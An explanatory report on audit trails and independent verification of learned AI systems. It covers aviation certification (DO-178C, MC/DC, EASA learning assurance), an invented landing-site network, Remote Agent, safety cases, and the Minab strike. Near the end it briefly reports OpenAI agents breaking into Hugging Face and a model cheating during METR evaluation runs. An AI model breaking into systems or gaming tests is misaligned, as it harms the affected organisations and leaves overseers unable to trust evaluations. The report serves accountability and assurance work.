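# Audit trails for AI decision logic before deployment: what independent verification of a learned system requires

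## What a pre-deployment audit trail records, and why learned systems are hard to audit

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct and check what a developer built, tested and approved, and that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail for AI as a chronological ledger that links technical events to human decisions. The technical entries cover the sources of the training data, the training run, the test results and the settings in use. The entries on human decisions record who approved a release, for what purpose and with which exceptions. Many developers summarise a model's abilities and limits in a short document called a model card, which describes the model at one moment. A ledger also records changes over time and who authorised them.

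An independent verifier, a person or body that checks claims about a system but neither built it nor depends on its approval, needs the audit trail entries made before the system goes into service. Engineers have well-established ways of checking such claims for conventional software. These methods are poorly suited to learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from numbers fitted to data rather than rules that people wrote.

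The matter became a public issue during the US–Iran war. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026); other counts are lower. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that includes a language model, and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for missing visible changes at the site, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays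 a later Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry also pointed to outdated intelligence, but said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale entries. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site, but on 23 October it still described the inquiry as unpublished and AI's role as unresolved. A trail showing which database entry Maven used, what it displayed and who approved the strike would settle much of this, but not whether the staff should have trusted Maven.

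### A written rule and a learned one

A smaller, entirely invented case is easier to analyze. Suppose an uncrewed survey aircraft photographs hill country, and its onboard software has to pick an emergency landing site from the camera images if the engine fails. One requirement is that the site must not slope by more than 8 degrees.

A programmer could meet that requirement with one line: "if slope exceeds 8 degrees, reject the site". A verifier can read the line, trace it back to the requirement, test it at 7.9 and 8.1 degrees, and know from the text alone that it will reject a site at 30 degrees. The slope measurement, which comes from a laser scanner or a terrain map, may be wrong, but the verifier can test for that separately.

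The developer of the invented aircraft instead trained a neural network. People labelled thousands of aerial photographs "safe" or "unsafe", and a training program adjusted the network until its answers mostly agreed with the labels, without anyone entering the number 8.

Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a fixed offset, and passes the total on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. For inputs x, weights w and offset b:

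output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

If a unit receives brightness values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 from three pixels, with weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3 and an offset of 0.1, the total is −0.2, so the unit outputs 0. If the middle pixel darkens from 0.9 to 0.3, the total becomes 0.28, and the unit outputs 0.28. Thousands of units do this in parallel, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. After many layers, the network produces one score between 0 and 1 for "safe to land here".

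The arithmetic is simple, and the network's ability lies entirely in its weights. During training, the program repeatedly compares the network's score with the label, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training rarely brings the error to zero. A deep network for computer vision has millions or billions of weights, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report on learned components in aircraft, cars and other systems that can kill people when they fail.

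The result is a file of weights that can be copied exactly, and a verifier can confirm that two copies are identical. But the weights are hard to interpret. The file contains millions of numbers, such as 0.0131 and −0.2207, and no single number represents slope or 8 degrees. If the survey flights all took place in the early morning, when steep ground casts long shadows, the network might have learned to reject shadows. It would then score well on morning photographs but accept a steep hillside at noon, and nobody could tell this by looking at the weights. The National Academies committee accepts that networks extract informative features from images. But it says that it is hard to determine where any such feature begins and ends, which makes it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting the network's internals. Researchers are working on this problem and have partial results.

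### Everything that fixes the output

A system with the same weights can accept a site on one computer and reject it on another, so a verifier has to identify exactly the logic state, which consists of the weights and everything else that determines how inputs become outputs. The photograph is an input and is not part of the logic state.

| Part of the logic state | In the invented aircraft | A change that could alter a decision |
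|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's fitted numbers | Retraining yields a similar test score but different answers on some sites |
| Code | Software that crops and shrinks the image, runs the network and ranks the sites | A new shrinking routine blurs out small rocks |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit numbers in training, 8-bit numbers in flight | Rounding moves a borderline score across the threshold |
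| Settings | A minimum score of 0.90 for acceptance | Someone lowers it to 0.80 to get more candidate sites |
| Tools | A stored map of buildings and power lines that the software consults | An old map lacks a new house |
| Hardware | Camera and onboard processor | A different processor adds the same numbers in another order and rounds differently |
| Prompts | None; a system built on a language model would have them | A reworded instruction shifts the answers |

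Ojewale and colleagues would list the prompts, tool connections and other settings that materially shape behaviour, but not every low-level detail. That standard is sensible for a bank investigating a complaint about its mortgage chatbot months later. It is too loose for a verifier who has to confirm that the aircraft on the runway is the one that passed the tests, because a low-level change, such as a change in rounding, can change the result for a borderline site.

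### Which system, what it did, what it will do

People use an audit trail to try to determine which system it describes, what that system did when someone examined it, and what it will do on the mission. The same records provide much stronger evidence for some of these answers than for others.

With good records, a verifier can check whether the deployed system is the one that was recorded. The verifier computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each file in the logic state and compares it with the signed list; the hardware needs a separate check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists a version of this among an internal auditor's tasks, which is to confirm cryptographically that the model in production is the one that went through the safety evaluation. Without access to the files, a verifier has to compare behaviour instead. *Mechanisms to Verify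 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers re-running the evaluations on the deployed model to see whether the results are similar. They need not be identical, since many models pick their outputs partly at random. A substitute model that gives similar answers on the known tests would therefore pass, and the paper expresses doubt about how well the method would work against a developer who is trying to cheat.

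Even when two systems' files match exactly, test results for one may not apply to the other. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) examines when regulators can treat two systems as "the same" under the EU's AI Act, so that test results for one can serve for the other. Among other things, the systems must have the same intended purpose, including the conditions of use and the assumptions about sensors and surroundings. By that test, evidence gathered for the survey aircraft over summer pasture would not carry over to its use over snowfields, even if every file were unchanged.

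Complete records can show conclusively what the system did under examination. A log that holds each test image, the score and the logic state lets the verifier run the same decision again and check whether it produces the same score. But the log may be incomplete. The developer may have flown 500 test approaches and logged only the best 300, and protection against later tampering will not reveal entries that were never made. The system may also give varying answers by design, as language models usually do, in which case a single logged answer is only one of many it could have given. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, make it standard to ask of any AI component how constant its response is when the same input is repeated.

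A complete log also does not give the reasons for an outcome. In the mortgage example, Ojewale and colleagues expect the trail to show which model version was live, which prompt it ran with and who had approved it. The bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why one customer received unsuitable advice. They state that a trail provides a verifiable sequence of events but does not prove that one event caused another.

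The mission has not happened yet, so there are no records of it to check. The verifier must instead argue that the system handled the test images well, that the mission will supply similar images, and that the system will therefore probably do well again. Records support the first step, but the second is a judgement about the world. Conventional software needs such a judgement too, but the verifier can read the written slope rule, which covers slopes that nobody tested. For the network, the verifier has only the tested cases and an opinion about how widely they apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, attaches a validity period to each finding, and auditors are expected to revisit the finding once changes to the system undercut its assumptions. For the survey aircraft, a change of season could also undercut those assumptions.

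### Verification and validation

Engineers split the checking of a system into two jobs with confusingly similar names. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification. Validation establishes whether the specification is the right one, so that a system which met it would do what people need in the place where they use it. (*Frontier AI Auditing* uses "verification" more widely, for confirming that any specific claim is true, and an independent verifier in that wider sense does both jobs.)

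Both belong to the V-model, the traditional order of work for safety-critical systems. Engineers analyse the requirements, write the specification, design and build the system, and then test it. The aim is to catch mistakes early. The National Academies note that errors found late cost far more to fix.

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification for a landing site requires a slope of at most 8 degrees, a clear area 30 metres across and no obstacle taller than half a metre. A lake meets all three requirements. Software that picks the lake has passed verification, and the fault lies in the specification, which only validation could have caught. A similar distinction appears in arguments about the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' claim that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed,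 which concerns verification. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. His complaint is about validation, so both claims can be true.

This distinction is less clear for a learned system, because much of its specification was never written and the labelled photographs serve in its place. If the labellers marked a few 10-degree slopes as "safe", a network that agrees with every label breaks the 8-degree requirement, and a test against more labels from the same people will not show it. The written requirement still exists, but the training program never used it. The National Academies committee says the large body of existing software safeguards does not generally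 fit machine learning, partly because the technology is not driven by a specification.

This leaves only the operating domain to validate, which is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as daylight, no snow and a given band of heights above ground. Larwood and colleagues, who work at an engineering consultancy, call validating such domains very challenging and an open research question. They add that a system may have trouble detecting that it has reached the edge of its domain.

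### From the test to the mission

The weak step is the claim that mission images will resemble test images. Resemblance is easy to define for a rule with one input, because 8.3 degrees lies between 8.2 and 8.4. But a photograph has as many dimensions as it has pixels. The National Academies point out that in a space that large, every image lies far from every other when compared by raw pixels, so it is hard to state which images the training data "covers". Many projects make the problem worse by training on data collected for another purpose. Current methods also have difficulty telling whether a new input is well covered, so the network can't be relied on to flag an unfamiliar image, and the survey aircraft may return a score of 0.97 for its first field of solar panels.

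Small changes to an input matter as well as new scenes. Larwood and colleagues call a system unstable if a slight change in its input can change its output drastically. The written slope rule is unstable by that definition, because its output flips between 7.9 and 8.1 degrees, but the verifier knows where the flip is and can ask for a margin around it, whereas a network's output flips at points nobody chose. In one demonstration, researchers altered the pixels of a school bus photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, classified the bus as an ostrich. The National Academies report progress against simple attacks of this kind, but no reliable defence against more sophisticated ones.

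The committee describes an error rate of 5 percent as excellent on ImageNet, the standard test for naming the object in a picture. Conventional methods for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The first figure is 50 million times the second, but they measure different things. The first counts wrong answers per picture, while the second describes a whole subsystem, which may contain backups and cross-checks. An aircraft that takes forty photographs during its descent need not crash because it misreads one. Still, the committee judges the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and concludes that engineers will have to design the surrounding system on the assumption that its perception is sometimes wrong.

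## How conventional safety-critical software is audited, and which steps fail for learned systems

Aviation has one of the best-documented ways of auditing software whose failure can kill people. Most of it follows DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA, or the equivalent ED-12C, published by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The document has no legal force, but regulators accept it as one way to show that software is fit to fly. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the European terms in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A developer who takes this route must satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce the required records.

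### The records behind an aviation approval

Engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft before they apply DO-178C, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. They use the result to assign each piece of software one of five levels, depending on what its failure would do. Level A is for failures that could kill several people and destroy the aircraft, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017).

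Level A has 71 objectives, and 30 of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it. The checker can be a colleague at the same company, so this is a weaker requirement than outside verification. Suppose the assessment puts the invented survey aircraft's landing-site software at level A because a glide into a village could kill people.

The developer then has to connect every requirement to the code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a chain that leads from each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases for that code, and the test results. An auditor follows the chain forward to look for requirements that nobody implemented, and backward to look for code that no requirement explains, such as a leftover debugging option that skips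 the slope check.

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute. This measure is called structural coverage, and the requirements for it get stricter with the level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

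The extra strictness catches real mistakes. Suppose the landing software should reject a site if the slope exceeds 8 degrees, *or* the clear area is less than 30 metres across, *or* an obstacle is taller than half a metre, and the programmer types "and" in place of "or". An engineer tests the program on a flat, empty field and on a steep, narrow ledge with a boulder on it. These two tests execute every statement and produce both outcomes, and the faulty program passes them both. MC/DC requires at least four tests:

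| Test | Slope too steep | Area too small | Obstacle too tall | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Accept |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Reject |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Reject |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the slope, so a correct program must give different results for them. The faulty program accepts both sites, so the engineer finds the error. The number of tests stays manageable, because a decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 such tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

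The remaining records let an outsider reconstruct what happened. A configuration index lists the exact version of each source file and of the finished program, with build instructions, so that someone else can rebuild the program and compare the two copies. Problem reports describe each fault, its cause and its correction. The developer may leave some faults uncorrected at approval, but must list them and explain why the aircraft is still safe. An accomplishment summary for the regulator compares the work with the plan agreed at the start and lists any departures.

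Confidence in the software comes from people reading the logic, tracing it and testing it against requirements they can also read. None of these steps yields a failure rate for the software.

### Other industries, and NASA's outside verifiers

Other standards follow the same pattern with different scales. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels and requires a more independent assessor at higher levels, up to a separate organisation. ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, grades a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver could still control the car. The National Academies note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in development, while the US road safety regulator more often does so near the end. A regulator that gets involved late depends much more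 on the developer's records.

NASA adds a separate team for independent verification and validation. NASA's *HR-39*, a handbook entry on crewed spacecraft that must keep their crews alive without help from Earth, places this team in design reviews, inspections and technical meetings while the work is going on. NASA's software assurance staff also watch safety-critical tests in person and check that the tests reach full code coverage under the MC/DC criterion. The developer must justify any gap in coverage. A functional audit then checks that the finished product performs as required, and a physical audit checks that the delivered item matches its documents.

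Under the handbook, staff also count defects in the tracing itself, such as requirements that trace to no parent requirement. This check takes little effort and an outsider can repeat it, but it works only if a person can read every item in the chain.

### Remote Agent

NASA had to verify software that made its own decisions long before neural networks were candidates for flight. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. It planned the probe's activities, carried out the plans and diagnosed faults, using logic that people had written. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had searched part of that logic for errors in 1997. Their paper, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describes that search and an error that appeared in flight.

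The researchers used a model checker, a tool that examines every state a program can reach, including every order in which parallel tasks can take turns. If a sequence of steps violates a stated property, the tool prints it. The full program was too large for this, so they took about 3,000 lines from the part that executed plans and rewrote them by hand as a simplified 500-line model. The rewriting took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about a week. The tool needed at most 20 seconds to check each version of the model, the largest of which had about 200,000 states.

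Tasks on the probe could lock a condition, such as "camera on", to keep other tasks from changing it. The researchers checked whether each task released all its locks before it ended, and whether every task that relied on a locked condition stopped if that condition failed anyway. The tool led them to five errors. Four arose because parallel tasks interrupted each other in ways the programmers had not foreseen, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice.

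In one of the four, a background task compared the locks with the state of the spacecraft, then slept until something changed. Just before sleeping, it checked a counter to see whether anything had changed while it was working. If a change arrived between that check and the start of the sleep, the task would miss it. The researchers suggested making the two steps indivisible, so that nothing could happen between them.

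On 18 May 1999, less than 24 hours after Remote Agent took over, its executive stopped because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between looking and sleeping, in another part of the code that programmers had written after the 1997 check ended. More than 300 hours of system-level ground testing had never triggered the fault, because it needed a very precise coincidence of timing.

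The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining 30 percent of the experiment's objectives that Friday. They also wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough and the fault was unlikely to recur. Meanwhile, Havelund's group set out to find the error independently. They had the source code and knew roughly which kind of communication had failed, but not where. They found the error in a weekend, partly because some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

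This is strong evidence that readable logic is valuable, because the fault had a location and a cause that an engineer can explain in a sentence, and people who had seen it once could recognise it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that any such check is complete. The 1997 model left out most of the program's details, and nobody proved that the simplification had preserved every error. The check also didn't cover code written afterwards. An audit trail that tied the 1997 result to particular files would have shown that the later code had never been model-checked, though someone would still have had to look. Remote Agent was also an experiment that a single command could switch off, and it did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software.

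### One requirement, traced twice

The table below uses the invented aircraft's 8-degree limit to show where this kind of audit stops working. One version of the software applies a written rule to a measured slope, and the other passes a photograph through the trained network.

| Link in the chain | Written rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to design | Compare the measured slope with 8 degrees | Tell the labellers to mark steeper sites "unsafe" |
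| Design to code | One line makes the comparison | General code multiplies and adds; no line mentions slope |
| Code back to requirement | The line exists because of the 8-degree limit | Each weight has its value because that value reduced the training error |
| Requirement to test | Slopes of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 degrees | Photographs of sites whose slopes surveyors have measured |
| Test to coverage | Unexecuted code points to a missing test | One photograph can execute all the code |

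The chain breaks between design and code. Everything specific to landing sites is in the network's weights, and the code that runs the network could also run one that sorts X-rays. An auditor can therefore trace that code only to the requirement that the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

An auditor cannot trace requirements to individual weights. Durand and colleagues explain that different subsets of weights matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single weight on the result. Engineers also do not derive the weights from physics or a requirement, as they would the constants in a conventional flight controller. Durand and colleagues conclude that an auditor would have to connect the requirements to the training data instead.

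That connection is useful, but it covers only what went into the training. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. This can happen even if every label is correct, so an auditor could confirm that every photograph of a steep site is labeled "unsafe" and still not know whether the network responds to slope or to shadow. The committee also points out that the data can never include every possible input, so it is always an incomplete specification.

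Coverage fails for a different reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. In the landing-site network, the only decision in the code for the units is whether a total is positive. One photograph sends values through thousands of units, so it is likely to trigger both outcomes. The coverage report could therefore correctly show 100 percent after one picture of a meadow, while giving the auditor no information about how the network handles steep hillsides.

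In hand-written software, programmers usually put each kind of behaviour in its own branch, so a test suite that executes every branch tests each kind at least once. A neural network runs the same instructions on different numbers whether it is handling a meadow, a cliff or solar panels, so a test suite can execute all of its code without testing each of these cases.

Problem reports also become harder to close. The suggested correction for the 1997 error in Remote Agent affected two neighbouring steps, and an engineer could work out what else depended on them. If the landing-site network accepts a quarry, the developer can add quarry photographs and train it again, but retraining may change any of its weights, so the new network may reject quarries but accept something else that the old one rejected. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests for every kind of site before closing the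 report about quarries.

Much of the conventional audit still works for learned systems. The code that crops the image and runs the network is ordinary software, so the auditor can trace it to requirements and measure its test coverage as usual. A configuration index can list a file of weights as easily as a file of code, and independent checkers can still witness tests. But the auditor can't trace a requirement to the learned logic that carries it out, and so can't confirm that the software does only what the requirements call for.

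### What regulators would accept in its place

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer has to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and can handle new and slightly altered inputs. Learning assurance adds a second V, for data management and training, to the traditional V-shaped development process, and engineers call the result a W.

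The developer writes down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness and correct labelling, and checks the data against them. An auditor should be able to trace each version of the model from the raw data through the training runs to the file installed on the aircraft. The developer also keeps test results on independent data and evidence that converting the model for the aircraft's computer did not degrade it. Another objective is to set a numerical limit on how badly the model may perform on unseen inputs, and an EASA research project has been looking for practical ways to do this. NASA similarly expects AI software to have a documented origin for every dataset and version control for evaluation data and results.

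For the survey aircraft, the time stamps in such records would quickly show that all the training flights took place in the early morning, and an auditor could then ask for photographs taken at noon.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom work at Xwing, a company that develops autonomous aircraft, propose a smaller minimum. They treat the network as a sealed component, as a certifier might treat a piece of hardware, and argue that the finished model and a certification dataset that a separate team keeps hidden from the developers are enough. Because the same training data could produce many different models, they think the finished model's performance across its operating domain is what matters. This approach would appeal to a company with trade secrets. But they also want the developer to confirm that no image from the certification set was used in development, and nobody else can check that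 without a record of the training images. An independent verifier must therefore either trust the developer on this point or see more than the proposed minimum.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude learned components at the most critical levels, A and B, and will consider only models trained by supervised learning before they enter service. The landing-site network is level A, so it would be excluded even with full records.

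The developer might try to lower the level by design. In an illustrative analysis of an aircraft that lands by camera, Durand and colleagues assigned level B to an error in the aircraft's position and level C to a failure to detect the runway. They stress that the network is a small part of a larger system, that it does not operate the controls, and that conventional safety layers check its output. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system. The developer of the survey aircraft would have to show through the safety assessment that the other parts contain the effects of a wrong answer. That will be hard if the check on the landing site relies on the same camera and the same out-of-date map.

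These principles are not yet binding rules. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comment had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

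The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. An aircraft that chooses its own landing site without human involvement would probably belong to a higher category, which EASA calls advanced automation. EASA (2026) addressed that category in draft guidance, Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August 2026.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard in parallel, which SAE International, an engineering association, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, starts from the same problem, that nobody can trace what a training program produces directly to what the aircraft needs. The draft treats the model and the software that prepares its data as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. Engineers set requirements for performance,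 data quality and process at the level of the whole system, and they must produce more records when a failure could do more harm.

The draft has limits much like EASA's. It covers uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and nothing above level C. It leaves cybersecurity and human factors for separate work. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

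Carmakers already have a published specification for AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO released in December 2024. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full international standard and with less agreement behind it. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to learned components. It calls for safety requirements for the AI system, requirements and checks for its datasets, test evidence, an assurance case that ties these together, and plans for monitoring the system in service. Like the aviation drafts, it gives an auditor more to examine around the network, but the auditor still cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

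The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins picked it as a trial because the risk is low. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The two sides agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document called an issue paper.

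That progress will not carry over easily to the survey aircraft. A developer who replaces an existing algorithm with a network can run both on the same inputs and compare their answers as often as needed. No earlier algorithm exists for the landing sites, so a person has to supply every correct answer by labeling a photograph or measuring the slope on site.

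## Agreeing the claims, the verifier and the access

The statement "the aircraft lands safely" is too vague to check. It doesn't specify the software version, the weather, or how many bad landings would prove it false. Before any test flights, the developer and the verifier have to break it down into claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to show them false. They also have to agree who will check the claims and what that person may see, because a verifier who can't look at the training data can't check a claim about it.

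### Five claims about one aircraft

For the invented survey aircraft, the list might look like this. The numbers are invented too.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Where it applies | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The aircraft runs release 4 of the landing software | Every aircraft of this type, at take-off | Every file matches the signed list |
| Training | The training photographs cover the whole day and include none from the certification set | Every training run that led to release 4 | At least 15 percent from each quarter of the daylight hours; no shared photographs |
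| Measured performance | The network rarely accepts an unsafe site | Hill pasture in daylight, no snow, 50 to 150 metres above ground | It accepts at most 1 percent of the unsafe test sites |
| Forbidden behaviour | The software never picks a site within 50 metres of a building on its map | All conditions, including snow and dusk | No violation in any test |
| Limits of use | The aircraft refuses to take off outside its operating domain | Snow, dusk and fog | It refuses in every trial |

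The performance claim needs the most work. "Unsafe" has to mean that a surveyor measured a slope above 8 degrees or found another listed fault, not just that a labeller marked the photograph "unsafe". The two sides also need to agree whether they are counting photographs or landings. A network that rejects every site would pass with a perfect score, so they need a second pass mark, for example that the network accepts at least 60 percent of the safe sites. An error rate of 1 percent would be far too high for the aircraft as a whole, so the developer must separately show that other parts of the aircraft catch most of those errors.

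*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, calls for audit rules that allow only two answers, compliant or non-compliant. Its model is financial auditing, where outsiders trust a company's accounts because an independent auditor has checked them against common rules. A two-answer rule works well for the identity claim, since a file either matches or it doesn't. For the performance claim, somebody first has to choose the 1 percent figure, which decides how much risk people on the ground must bear. No test result can settle that choice, so a regulator or the aircraft's customer should have a say as well as the developer.

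Without published criteria for approval, a developer can't know what to aim for. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staffer, complains that the US government was restricting new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI although nobody, including the officials, knew what a model had to do to be approved. It predicted that the government would refuse every general release until a standard existed. The prediction was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the complaint about missing criteria was reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that auditors have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for such systems.

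### What the system must never do

Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argue that learned systems need negative requirements, which state what the system must not do under any conditions, as well as the more common requirements that state what it must do. Fasano is a US Navy officer and Silva is a Navy engineer, and they write about undersea vehicles that operate for long periods without reliable contact with people. They observe that military safety analyses often imply such limits, but programmes rarely write them down as formal requirements that someone has to test.

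Their method starts from a hazard or a policy. For the survey aircraft, the hazard is gliding into a house, and the negative requirement is the 50-metre rule in the table. Engineers then trace the rule to the parts of the system that must uphold it, here the stored map and the code that ranks the sites. They test the system in scenarios designed to provoke a violation, such as an otherwise ideal meadow with a farmhouse at its edge, and repeat those tests after every retraining.

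Fasano and Silva would enforce the rules in a separate software component that stays the same when the developer updates the learned part. This avoids much of the difficulty of tracing, because an auditor can read the 50-metre rule in that component and check that every choice of site passes through it.

The approach has two weaknesses for the aircraft. First, the separate component can enforce only rules about things it can measure. It can easily measure the distance to a mapped building, but "never land on people" requires software that recognises people in a photograph, which would probably be another learned network with errors of its own. Second, an absolute rule may be impossible to follow in an emergency. If the engine fails over a village, every site within reach may lie within 50 metres of a house, and the aircraft will still come down. The developer and the verifier therefore have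 to agree in advance which rule the aircraft should break first. Fasano and Silva's study is a qualitative thesis based on existing literature and cases, so it does not measure how well the method works.

### The argument that connects claims to evidence

Even if all five claims pass, someone must still explain why together they show that the aircraft is safe. Engineers set out that explanation in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

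The safety case for the survey aircraft might start from the claim that an emergency landing over hill pasture is acceptably unlikely to kill anyone. The supporting claims would be that the network seldom accepts a bad site, that the map rule keeps the aircraft away from houses, and that the aircraft flies only in daylight without snow. The safety case would cite the evidence for each claim. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions. Here, the map must be up to date, because the 50-metre rule fails if a new house is missing from the map, and the network may not recognise the house either. A verifier could now ask how old the map is, which none of the five claims covers.

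Habli also helped write AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021 for building safety cases for learned components. It has six stages, in which developers define the component's role in the system's safety, write its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they produce evidence and fill in a template for that part of the argument. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. But it sets no pass marks for safety, so developers must choose and defend their own.

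*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to the most capable general-purpose models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI adopted part of this after a summer of serious incidents, including one in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

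卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case must cover how the training discourages misbehaviour, how the company isolates the model from the outside world, and how it monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If staff fail to respond to a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically.

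The dissenting report is a good idea, because people who write a safety case naturally look for evidence in its favour. But the dissenter, the reviewers and the training team all work for the same company. 卜 reports that auditors are to get enough access to check the argument, but doesn't say who would choose them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. It names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the September plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the industry far ahead of where it stood.

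### Fixing the rules before the test

A developer who chooses a scoring rule after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the results look good. Even an honest evaluator faces a similar problem if the rules aren't settled beforehand. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The same test runs gave 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

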